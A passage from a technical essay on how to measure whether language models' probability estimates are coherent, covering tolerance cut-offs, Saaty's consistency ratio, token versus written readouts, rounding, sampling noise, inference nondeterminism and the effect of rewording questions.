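Freedman and Toni are stricter still. They wrote a more specific and a more general version of each claim, and required the model to give the specific version a strictly lower probability than the original and the general version a strictly higher one. They count a tie as a failure because, they argue, the claims in each pair always differ by some possibility with a probability above zero. When asked for probabilities directly, the seven models met the requirement for 58% of the specific versions and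 72% of the general ones, on average.

That may be true of the claims, but coherence allows ties, and a model that answers in steps of 5% cannot express a difference of one point. Freedman and Toni averaged five answers per question, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Their success rates therefore measure both whether the answers are coherent and whether the models can tell similar claims apart.

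Noise is a problem even when ties are allowed. The coherent model from the earlier examples gives answers with a standard deviation of 0.02. This noise will reverse the order of two nested claims about 4% of the time if their true probabilities differ by 0.05, and 36% of the time if they differ by 0.01. Zero tolerance is therefore reasonable for claims whose probabilities are far apart, but it produces many false alarms for claims that are nearly equivalent. Li and colleagues avoid many of these false alarms by counting only reversals larger than 0.05. Jev had such reversals in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's first-token probabilities had them in 14.5%.

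High stakes can also justify zero tolerance. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release 1,560 defendants on bail, then asked again after making their criminal records better or worse. For 78 defendants, the model's decision moved in the wrong direction, for example by becoming more favourable when the record got worse. The researchers consider even one such case unacceptable in a real court. The count depends on what qualifies as a change, because the model could also answer that it was undecided. Only 10 of the 78 decisions switched between yes and no.

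### Saaty's ratio and random answers

Decision analysts face a similar problem with the analytic hierarchy process, a method Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s for ranking options by comparing them two at a time. Someone might judge that A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C. To be consistent, they should also judge A to be six times as good as C, but people often give some other number.

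Saaty's method puts all the comparisons among n options in a table and computes the table's largest eigenvalue, λ. This number equals n if the judgments are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. The consistency index is

CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1)

The method then divides CI by the average index of tables filled with random judgments to get the consistency ratio. Saaty's usual rule accepts judgments with a ratio of up to 0.10, which means their CI is at most a tenth of the random average.

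The rule tolerates quite large contradictions between individual judgments. For three options, the average random index in Saaty's early tables is 0.58. If the person in the example says A is three times as good as C, half of what consistency requires, the ratio is 0.05 and the judgments pass. If the person says twice as good, the ratio is 0.12 and the judgments fail.

Dividing by a random baseline is useful for language models because it adjusts for the number of questions. Larger sets of questions create more chances for error, but random answers to them are also more incoherent. None of the language-model papers above sets its cut-off this way. If the two answers in a complement check were independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, their sum would miss 1 by a third on average, so a tenth of the random level would be a tolerance of 0.033. Jev's average miss of 0.064 is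 19% of the random level, and the average miss of 0.293 for Qwen's first-token probabilities is 88%.

The baseline depends on what "random" means. If each random answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average miss is 0.5 and the tolerance rises to 0.05. The fraction of the baseline to tolerate is also a choice, because comparing a model with random answers gives the violation a scale but doesn't determine how much better than random the model needs to be. Critics of Saaty's method, including the computer scientist Waldemar Koczkodaj, have objected that 0.10 is a rule of thumb, and Saaty later recommended 0.05 for three options and 0.08 for four.

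### The same answers under different cut-offs

The next table converts each cut-off, where possible, to the error it would allow on a complement check with answers near 0.50. "Convention" means a round number that several papers use without justifying it.

| Source | Cut-off | Allowed miss near 0.50 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Guaranteed profit of 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% | 0.002, 0.01 or 0.02 | None stated |
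| Potash | Log-odds gap of 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.025 or 0.12 | None stated |
| Potash | Interval for persistent incoherence excludes zero | Depends on the noise | Noise, with a conventional 95% level |
| Saaty | A tenth of the random level | About 0.03, if adapted as above | Random baseline, with a conventional fraction |
| Freedman and Toni | Sum off by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 | 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 | Convention |
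| Li and colleagues | Sum off by 0.10 | 0.10 | Convention |
| Paleka and colleagues | Arbitrage metric of 0.01 | 0.10 | Worked example |
| Kotawala | L2 distance of 0.05 or 0.10 | 0.07 or 0.14 | Convention |
| Kotawala | L2 distance of 0.15 or 0.22 | 0.21 or 0.31 | Betting losses |
| Fluri and colleagues | Score of 0.2 | 0.20 | None stated |

Suppose two models each estimate the chance that Alder wins an election and, separately, the chance that Alder does not. One gives 0.54 and 0.54, and the other gives 0.90 and 0.18. Both pairs sum to 1.08.

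| Cut-off | 0.54 and 0.54 | 0.90 and 0.18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score above 0.2 | Pass | Pass |
| Sum off by more than 0.10 | Pass | Pass |
| Sum off by more than 0.05 | Fail | Fail |
| L2 distance above 0.05 | Fail (0.057) | Fail (0.057) |
| L2 distance above 0.15 | Pass | Pass |
| Guaranteed profit of at least 1% | Fail (4%) | Fail (4%) |
| Arbitrage metric of at least 0.01 | Pass (0.006) | Fail (0.014) |
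| Log-odds gap above 0.5 | Pass (0.32) | Fail (0.68) |
| Both answers on the same side of 0.5 | Fail | Pass |

Each pair passes some tests and fails others. Which model is worse also depends on which of the last three rows is used. Only the confident model, which puts the chance of an Alder defeat at either 10% or 18%, fails on the arbitrage metric and the log-odds gap. That difference would matter to someone insuring against a defeat. The other model is the only one that fails the rule about 0.5, because its estimates would lead a system that acts on anything more likely than not to prepare for both a victory and a defeat.

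A cut-off for a single set of answers does not determine how many failed sets should count against a model. These papers mostly report the share of sets that fail, without saying what share would be acceptable. A high share does not necessarily indicate a problem, since noise alone made that same coherent model fail 29% of complement checks at a tolerance of 0.03.

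## How much depends on the way the number is read out?

The same model can pass or fail the same coherence check depending on how its probabilities are read out. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B about a set of statements and their negations. The probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to 0.74 on average when the researchers computed them from the model's answer tokens, and to 1.05 when the model wrote them as numbers. The model was the same and the questions differed only in the instruction on how to answer, so at least part of this incoherence comes from the readout.

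### Probabilities from answer tokens

A language model writes text one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual token readout compares two possible openings of the reply to a yes/no question:

stated probability = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

But "yes" and "no" can each be written as several tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, has four tokens for "yes", with or without a capital letter and with or without a leading space. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) asked it 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture. It always began its answer with a capitalised token that included the space. They also tried a readout that compares the lower-case tokens without the space, which the model never wrote. On the hardest 3,000 questions, the model answered "yes"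 45% of the time, but this readout gave 76%. Choosing the tokens from each model's own vocabulary solved the problem for LLaVA and four other models.

Counting only some spellings of an answer can make a coherent model look incoherent. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.40. It always capitalises "Yes" but writes "No" and "no" equally often, and the readout counts only the capitalised forms. The event then gets 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75 and the negation gets 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30) = 0.57, for a total of 1.32 instead of 1.

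Synonyms cause the same problem. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described how "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single answer. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this split cannot change which answer ranks first as long as the other wordings hold less probability than the gap between the top two answers. Accuracy is then unaffected, but a coherence check uses the probability itself, which can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

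The probability of an answer longer than one token can't be read from its first token alone. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) points out that the first token's probability is only an upper bound on the probability of the full answer, and that several answers can begin with the same token. Some models split the number 23 into "2" and "3", so *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) multiplies the probability of "2" by the probability that "3" follows it, and counts "2" as a complete answer only if the reply then ends.

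The formula also ignores every token that is not an answer. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.50, "no" has 0.30, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to words like "Based", which open a longer reply. The formula gives 0.625, but the right figure is 0.70 if all the longer replies would have ended in "yes", and 0.50 if they would all have ended in "no". When the answer tokens have a total probability of m, the readout can be wrong by up to 1 − m. A complement sum adds two readouts, so it can be wrong by up to the sum of their maximum errors. With a tolerance of 0.05 on the complement check, the answer tokens must have a total probability of at least 0.975, averaged over the two readouts, to rule this out as the cause of a warning. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* sets aside answers where this total is below 0.90, which is sensible but would still allow an error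 of up to 0.20 on a complement sum.

### A lean towards "yes" or "no"

A model may favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Suppose a model is coherent, but the readout lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 1 on every question. If the model's underlying probabilities for an event and its negation are both 0.50, each is read out as 0.27, for a total of 0.54. If they are 0.90 and 0.10, they are read out as 0.77 and 0.04, for a total of 0.81. In both cases the two log-odds add up to −2 instead of 0, a gap of 2, so the log-odds gap is better than the total probability for recognising a uniform bias.

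Real models lean towards one answer less uniformly. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put 3,394 English questions about legal texts to five models. Some versions offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and others asked for a yes or no. Switching to yes/no questions increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that the models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

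A complement check on Braun's own counts shows the opposite lean. "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" are opposites, so the shares of "yes" answers should add up to 1. The sum is between 1.20 and 1.30 for four of the models and 0.98 for GPT-4o. The direction of the lean therefore depends on which wordings are compared, and a tester can't measure it on one type of question and subtract it from the results on another.

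A model's tendency to answer "no" can also hide incoherence. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, asked four small models whether a set of premises proves a conclusion and, separately, whether it proves the opposite. The premises may prove neither, so the two probabilities are incoherent only if they sum to more than 1. Qwen2.5-3B had an average violation of 0.025 on 204 problems, mostly because it answered "no" to both questions. It gave a definite verdict on only 7.4% of the problems.

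### Written numbers and rounding

Asking a model to write its probability avoids the problems with answer tokens, but models use few of the numbers on the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their answers to test questions from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct.

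Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, reduced the crowding of answers at the ends of the scale by asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. The share of answers at the ends fell in all 15 configurations tested, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. The averages also tended to move less when the model received new evidence, by up to 13.7 points, so the method can lose information.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that a model that gives only a few distinct values has some unavoidable error even if it is consistent. Rounding to the nearest multiple of a step δ moves each answer by at most δ/2, so it can change a complement sum, which adds two answers, by at most δ. That is 0.01 at two decimals and 0.05 in steps of five percentage points. Rounding can raise the guaranteed profit by at most δ/2, which is 0.005 at two decimals and 0.00005 at four.

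In a complement check, a coherent model's rounding errors cancel unless its estimates fall exactly halfway between two rounded values. For example, 0.604 and 0.396 round to 0.60 and 0.40, which sum to 1, but 0.605 and 0.395 can become 0.61 and 0.40, which sum to 1.01. If the two answers also vary independently each time the model is asked, the rounding errors no longer cancel, and they add a typical error of about 0.004 to the sum when rounding to two decimals, or 0.02 when rounding to the nearest five percentage points.

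The number of decimals matters more when a model is nearly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimals and found an average profit of 0.0021 against GPT-OSS-120B. If they had asked for two, rounding alone could have produced more than twice that profit.

A model asked for four decimals may still round its answers more coarsely. In the stock example from the same paper, the answers 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 equal 24, 23 and 49 sixtieths, and the prompt listed 60 past returns, so the model may have been counting days. Rounding to sixtieths could produce a profit of up to 0.0083. The profit in the example was 0.0111, but the average profit was well below 0.0083. A tester should therefore work out δ from the answers a model gives.

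Coarse rounding does not explain the larger violations in older models. Freedman and Toni also computed each estimate by averaging the five most likely number tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If a model put 0.80 on "95" and 0.18 on "90", for example, the estimate was about 94. GPT-4o still missed the complement requirement by more than 5 points in 75% of checks, compared with 82% when it wrote the number directly.

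### One model, two readouts

Li and colleagues compared these effects on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items the model had to decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60 it had to decide whether passages from a medical paper support a yes, a no or an uncertain answer to the paper's research question. For each label the researchers asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions.

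They put these questions to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode switched off. For Qwen's token readout, they added up the probabilities of the different spellings of "yes" and did the same for "no". For the written readout, they asked for a probability for each word.

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average miss | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| 95% interval | 0.055 to 0.072 | 0.270 to 0.316 | 0.098 to 0.148 |
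| Average sum of the pair | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Changing Qwen's readout shifted its average miss by 0.171, about three times the difference between Jev and Qwen's written answers. If a ranking uses a different readout for each model, it may therefore mostly reflect differences between the readouts.

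Li and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap between Jev and Qwen's first-token probabilities:

- **Lost probability.** The answer tokens held a median of 0.968 of the probability. By the bound above, two such answers can shift a sum by at most 0.064. Dropping every pair in which either answer had less than 0.8 on these tokens left Qwen's average miss at 0.292.
- **Confidence.** A more confident system has less room to miss. On the 253 pairs where both systems gave the statement a similar probability, Jev missed by 0.028 and Qwen by 0.257, so the gap stayed at 0.229.
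- **Double negation.** "Not a contradiction" is a double negative that a model could misread. Without the two labels of this kind, Jev's miss was 0.057 and Qwen's rose to 0.385.

A uniform lean towards "no" doesn't explain Qwen's result either. Such a lean would produce smaller misses where the model is more confident, as in the example with 0.90 and 0.10. Qwen's average misses were 0.296 for its least confident answers, 0.333 for the middle group and 0.272 for its most confident.

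The incoherence seems to come from statements about what a label is not. Since exactly one of three labels applies, the answers to "is X" must average 1/3 and the answers to "is not X" must average 2/3. Qwen's first-token answers were too low by 0.095 and 0.169, respectively, while its written answers were too high by 0.009 and 0.046. Replacing "not X" with "either Y or Z" increased the first-token shortfall from 0.169 to 0.232, so the word "not" isn't the cause. Jev's excess came mainly from "is X", which also explains its three-way total of 1.14.

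The results come from one language model without reasoning, and Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5 passed the complement check almost perfectly. Jev's low figure also does not carry over to other checks. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compared Jev's probabilities for broad categories with those for the detailed options within them. The average distance between the two sets, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, was between 0.219 and 0.349 on three datasets.

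Asking questions together or separately can matter as much as how the number is read out. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 events in one request, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level of rounding error. But Jev's average miss stayed at 0.064 when Li and colleagues sent all the questions about an item together. To find out what separate users will see, a tester has to ask the questions separately.

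### How saturated answers pass

A model that writes 1.0 for everything passes any check that multiplies probabilities, because 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0. Matta and colleagues found something close to this pattern in Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They used two-step questions, such as "Who is married to the director of this film?" (an invented example). Confidence in the full answer should equal confidence in the director times confidence in the spouse given the director. The model's written confidence differed from that product by 0.060 on average. When confidence was instead measured as the share of 16 sampled replies that agreed, the difference was 0.257.

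The written numbers did much worse on a check that saturated confidences fail. Sampled replies to a single question often contain several incompatible answers, and the confidences in those answers should sum to 1. The written numbers missed that total by about 5 on average, as if six incompatible answers had each received a confidence near 1. A tester who suspects saturation should therefore include questions about mutually exclusive outcomes.

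Reasoning can also push token probabilities close to 0 or 1. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reason and answer several times in the same conversation. After one round, the probability of its answer tokens rose almost to 1 without any gain in accuracy. Once the reasoning has settled on an answer, the next token mainly reflects that answer, so token probabilities read at that point may look coherent only because they are all close to 0 or 1.

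### How much of the 31% could be noise?

Matta and colleagues also report that in 31.0% of cases, a larger share of replies agreed for the full question than for its easier second step. They attribute this to the model, arguing that nobody can be more confident of both steps than of one.

A violation can come from the readout as well as from the model's beliefs. To separate the two, Matta and colleagues propose checking whether the readout gives the same number when the question is reworded. If it does, any remaining violation is evidence that the beliefs are incoherent. The share of agreeing replies fails this test because it changes by an average of 0.163 with rewording, so by their rule the 31% cannot be attributed to the model's beliefs.

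Sampling error is a more basic problem. If the true share is p, a share based on n replies has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.125 when p is 0.50 and n is 16. The difference between two such shares has a standard error of 0.177. The table shows how often a coherent model would by chance appear to violate the rule if its true confidence in the full question is 0.50.

| True confidence in the second step | Apparent violations |
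| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 43% |
| 0.55 | 32% |
| 0.60 | 23% |
| 0.70 | 9% |

Noise could therefore produce all of the 31% if the two true confidences usually differ by about 0.05, but less than a third of it if they usually differ by 0.20. Even for a very confident model, with a true share of 0.98 for both questions, chance alone gives a rate of 21%. Matta and colleagues describe the drops in confidence as substantial, and noise would rarely explain a drop of more than about 0.35 (two standard errors), but the 31% includes drops of every size.

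Using the largest share as the model's confidence biases the estimate upward. If two answers are equally likely, the larger share among 16 replies averages 0.60 instead of 0.50. With four equally likely answers, the largest share averages 0.38 instead of 0.25. Replies to the harder question are usually more scattered, so the model's confidence on that question tends to be inflated more. This narrows the gap in confidence between the two questions and makes reversals more common.

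The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens, can reverse the order of two confidences even without noise. The temperature of 0.5 used here in effect squares the probabilities of one-token answers and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the full question has a leading answer at 0.40 and six rivals at 0.10, while the second step has two answers at 0.50. The leading answer to the full question appears in 73% of replies and each answer to the second step in 50%, although the original confidences were in the right order.

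Some of the violations may not be incoherent. Suppose a model confidently names the wrong director and can correctly name that person's spouse. It will have high confidence in its answer to the full question, but may have very low confidence when the question names the real director. The two confidences concern different people, so no rule of probability connects them. The same mistake would inflate the average deviation from the product rule, which is 0.257. Sampling error alone accounts for at most about 0.14 of that.

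Matta and colleagues argue that the differences between rewordings are not just noise, because they grew as the number of replies rose from 4 to 16. They did not run that test on the 31%. Using few replies can also hide differences, since with a single reply the largest share is always 1. The rates for other models, which range from 14% to 40%, don't settle the matter either, because the standard errors imply that each is based on only about 14 to 40 questions.

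Even an unlimited number of replies might not reveal a model's probabilities, because a model can give its most likely answer almost every time. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to name one travel destination produced two different places, while a single request for a list with probabilities produced 35.

A share based on 16 replies is too noisy for the usual cut-offs. If a coherent model's true answers to a question and its complement are both 0.50, the two shares will add up to less than 0.90 or more than 1.10 in 60% of complement checks. Reducing the standard error of each share to 0.02 would take 625 replies per question.

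## How much comes from repetition and rewording?

The probabilities a model writes in its answers and its token probabilities both vary when someone repeats or rewords a question. A tester can measure the variation from repetition by asking the same question again, but measuring the variation from rewording takes several versions of each question.

### Why identical questions get different answers

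Answers vary partly because the software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. At a sampling temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, responded to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that temperature and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

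The replies differ because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the order of addition depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then changes too. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and with them all 1,000 replies were identical.

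On another test, these routines took 42 seconds to do what the standard ones did in 26. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic computation is used mostly for debugging and verification. Servers save time by reusing stored computations for text they have already processed. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), this can also change the answer, even without batching, when the server handles one request at a time. This may especially affect coherence tests, because their questions often begin with the same long passage.

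Many commercial services don't let users set the temperature. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, couldn't set it for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models they tested. A tester therefore has to measure how much answers vary when the same question is repeated, and this differs a lot between systems. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system built on GPT-5.4 five times on the same 50 prediction-market questions, and the answers to a question had an average standard deviation of 0.041. In tests by Li and colleagues, Jev's answers to identical questions differed by only 0.012 on average, and Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities by 0.005. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that models whose token probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to this kind of variation.

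### Why noise looks like incoherence

Suppose a coherent model's probabilities for an event and its complement sum to 0.96 the first time and 1.04 the second. The average sum is 1, but the average violation is 0.04, because each violation is an absolute value and the two errors don't cancel. Adding more questions makes the estimate of the average violation more precise, but the average stays well above zero.

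If the noise in a check follows a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the average violation of a coherent model is

noise floor = √(2/π) × σ ≈ 0.80σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the whole check. A complement sum contains two answers, so if each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.041, as in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, σ is 0.058 and the noise floor is 0.046. If a forecaster were coherent apart from this noise, its complement sums would still differ from 1 by more than 0.05 in 39% of checks and by more than 0.10 in 8%.

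Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used this kind of floor to test whether a model's probability for an event shifts when the prompt also describes the payoffs of a decision. They removed the floor by subtracting squares:

excess = √(observed² − floor²), or 0 if the floor is larger

They subtracted squares because variances, unlike standard deviations, add up for independent quantities. The result is exact if the true violations also follow a normal distribution around zero. If instead every true violation is 0.05 in the same direction, and each answer has a standard deviation of 0.02, the formula gives 0.046. Yamin and colleagues warn that the floor is a reference point and that subtracting it can't recover the true value.

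### Asking everything twice

Li and colleagues estimated the noise floor for Jev directly, by repeating every question a few minutes after the first round. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two answers to an "is X" question, and n₁ and n₂ the two answers to its "is not X" counterpart. Their formula is

noise floor = average over all pairs of |(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2

The part between the bars is the change in the complement sum from one round to the next. Any violation present in both rounds cancels, leaving the difference between two rounds of noise. That difference has √2 times the standard deviation of the noise in one round, so the formula divides by √2.

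Suppose a model answers 0.60 and 0.46 in the first round and 0.62 and 0.45 in the second. The sums are 1.06 and 1.07, so the violations are 0.06 and 0.07, but the pair adds only 0.01/√2, or about 0.007, to the estimate of the noise floor. The formula is exact for independent normal noise but approximate for Jev, because Jev reports only two decimals and gave the identical answer 39% of the time.

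The formula gives a floor of 0.013 for Jev. Subtracting the square of this floor from the square of the average violation, 0.064, and taking the square root leaves 0.063. Li and colleagues got the same figure by averaging the two rounds before measuring the violation. For Qwen's first-token probabilities, the floor measured on 20 repeated items was only 0.006.

These floors cover only the variation from resending identical text within a short time. The study used one wording for each statement and one for its negation, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.064 violation comes from wording. Wording may matter, though, because Jev's answers to the "not X" and "either Y or Z" questions, which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the violation.

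Most of that difference is in one direction, with the "either" wording producing estimates 0.050 lower on average. When Li and colleagues replaced "not X" with that wording, the average complement sum fell from 1.05 to 1.00, but the average violation fell only from 0.064 to 0.054. Jev's overall excess on complement pairs therefore depends on how the question describes the complement, but most of the inconsistency on individual items remains when the wording changes.

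### Potash's three wordings

Potash measured the effect of wording by asking the same questions in three ways. In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the records it is given. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The correct probability of closure is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, which gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307 overall. The model answers five questions in separate conversations: whether the plant will close, whether the Gazette is careful, whether the Gazette is careless, whether the plant will close if the Gazette is careful, and whether the plant will close if the Gazette is careless.

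Other items involve a faulty pump with three possible causes, tables of battery tests, and invented claims built from several linked facts. Some items state every number, and others use only words such as "usually". Each of the seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. For each set of answers, Potash computed a signed gap:

r = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of the total-probability sum

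Sixty items were in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". They provided 83 total-probability checks, since some items have two different sets of cases. The analysis treats the gap for check i in wording k as a fixed part plus noise:

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

The fixed part μᵢ is the persistent incoherence in that check. Two formulas estimate the size of each part across all the checks:

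- noise² = the average, over the checks, of the variance between the three gaps
- persistent² = the average, over the checks, of (mean of the three gaps)² − noise²/3

The second formula subtracts noise²/3 because averaging three gaps doesn't remove all the noise. Even with no persistent incoherence, the square of their mean would average noise²/3.

Here are invented gaps for two models on two checks each:

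| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady model, check 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Steady model, check 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.01 |
| Unstable model, check 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Unstable model, check 2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.13 |

The absolute gaps average 0.30 for both models. The steady model's noise is √0.01 = 0.10. Its squared means average (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10, and subtracting 0.01/3 leaves 0.097, so the persistent part is √0.097 = 0.31. The unstable model's noise is √0.13 = 0.36. Its squared means average only 0.01, less than the 0.13/3 = 0.043 expected from noise alone. Subtracting therefore gives a negative value, and Potash sets such values to zero.

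A fixed correction may not help either. The steady model's gaps average 0.1, but subtracting 0.1 from each would leave means of 0.3 and −0.3. Potash's real models were mostly like this. A shared lean in one direction accounted for at most a sixth of the squared persistent part in every model except GLM 5.3, where it was about 40% of a small total.

| Model | Average violation | Noise | Persistent part | 95% interval |
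| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

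All figures are in log-odds. The average violation is not directly comparable with the other columns, which are based on squares and so give more weight to a few large gaps. DeepSeek's persistent part can therefore exceed its average violation. Half its gaps were no larger than 0.013, but it was consistently wrong on a few items.

The contrast between GLM and Gemini is clearest in what averaging would achieve. If a user averages the gap over n wordings, its typical (root-mean-square) size is √(persistent² + noise²/n):

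| Wordings averaged | GLM 5.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Averaging could remove about four fifths of GLM's typical violation and half of Gemini's, so noise is a large part of both models' violations when someone asks only once.

The two models have the same average violation, 0.26, partly because of the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, GLM's average gap is 4.9 and Gemini's is 3.5. Clipping probabilities at 0.001 instead of 0.01 raises Gemini's average violation to 0.37 and barely changes GLM's, because Gemini gives more answers of exactly 0 or 1.

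Noise also depends on the type of question. For Claude Opus 5.5 it was 0.07 on items that stated every number and 0.43 on items described in words, so a noise estimate from one kind of question can be badly wrong for another. Models sometimes reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, but the answers with more reasoning were not clearly more or less coherent.

### Are three wordings enough?

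The intervals in the table are wide because they are based on only 83 checks. They may still be too narrow, because Potash resampled the checks as if they were independent. When one item provides two checks, both use the same direct answer, so an error in that answer affects both.

A rough calculation shows how small a persistent part such a study can detect. Suppose a perfectly coherent model has normally distributed noise of 0.53, the same size as GLM's. With 83 checks in three wordings each, its estimated persistent part would exceed 0.17 about one time in twenty. GLM's estimate of 0.11 is below this limit, and Gemini's 0.28 is well above it. Using ten wordings would lower the limit to about 0.09. Reaching that limit with three wordings would take fifteen times as many checks, so adding wordings makes the test more sensitive with fewer queries.

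The bigger weakness is that the three wordings differ only in their opening phrase. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested smaller and larger changes to a prompt for labelling text. Replacing words with synonyms moved the results by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but restructuring the clauses moved them by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings. Potash's changes resemble the synonym replacements, so Potash's study probably underestimates how much answers would vary among users who phrase questions in their own way.

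A wording effect can also look like persistent incoherence if all versions of a question use similar wording. When asking how likely closure is if the Gazette is careful, Potash always told the model to suppose that it learned this "from a completely reliable check". If that phrase makes models overconfident, it distorts the conditional probabilities in all three versions, and the analysis counts the effect as persistent incoherence. Potash lists the single phrasing as a limitation.

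Adding a few more versions of a prompt may not show how much the wording matters. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the number of different answers to benchmark questions was still rising after five paraphrases. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far a confident assertion pushes models towards an answer, and found effects of 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points with three types of prompt. The paper says that with only three types, its interval can't be assumed to cover untested prompts.

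Each model answered each wording once, so Potash's noise figures include both wording noise and repeat noise. Separating them requires repeated runs as well as multiple wordings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured repeat noise with ten random seeds on one prompt, and wording noise with 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0. *Brittlebench* (2026) used analysis of variance to divide the variation in benchmark scores among item difficulty, wording and run.

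For a fixed number of requests, it is better to spread them over many wordings. If a tester uses k wordings and asks each m times, the noise left in the average answer is

√(wording noise²/k + repeat noise²/(k × m))

Suppose the wording noise is 0.04, the repeat noise is 0.02, and the tester can make twelve requests. Asking one wording twelve times leaves a noise of 0.040, because repetition doesn't reduce the wording noise. Three wordings asked four times each leave 0.024, and twelve wordings asked once each leave 0.013. Six wordings asked twice each leave 0.017, but they also let the tester estimate both kinds of noise.

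Asking for several estimates in one reply is not a substitute for this. Jhang (2026) notes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that five estimates from one request are not independent samples, since the earlier ones are in the model's context when it generates the later ones.

### A steady model that irrelevant remarks can upset

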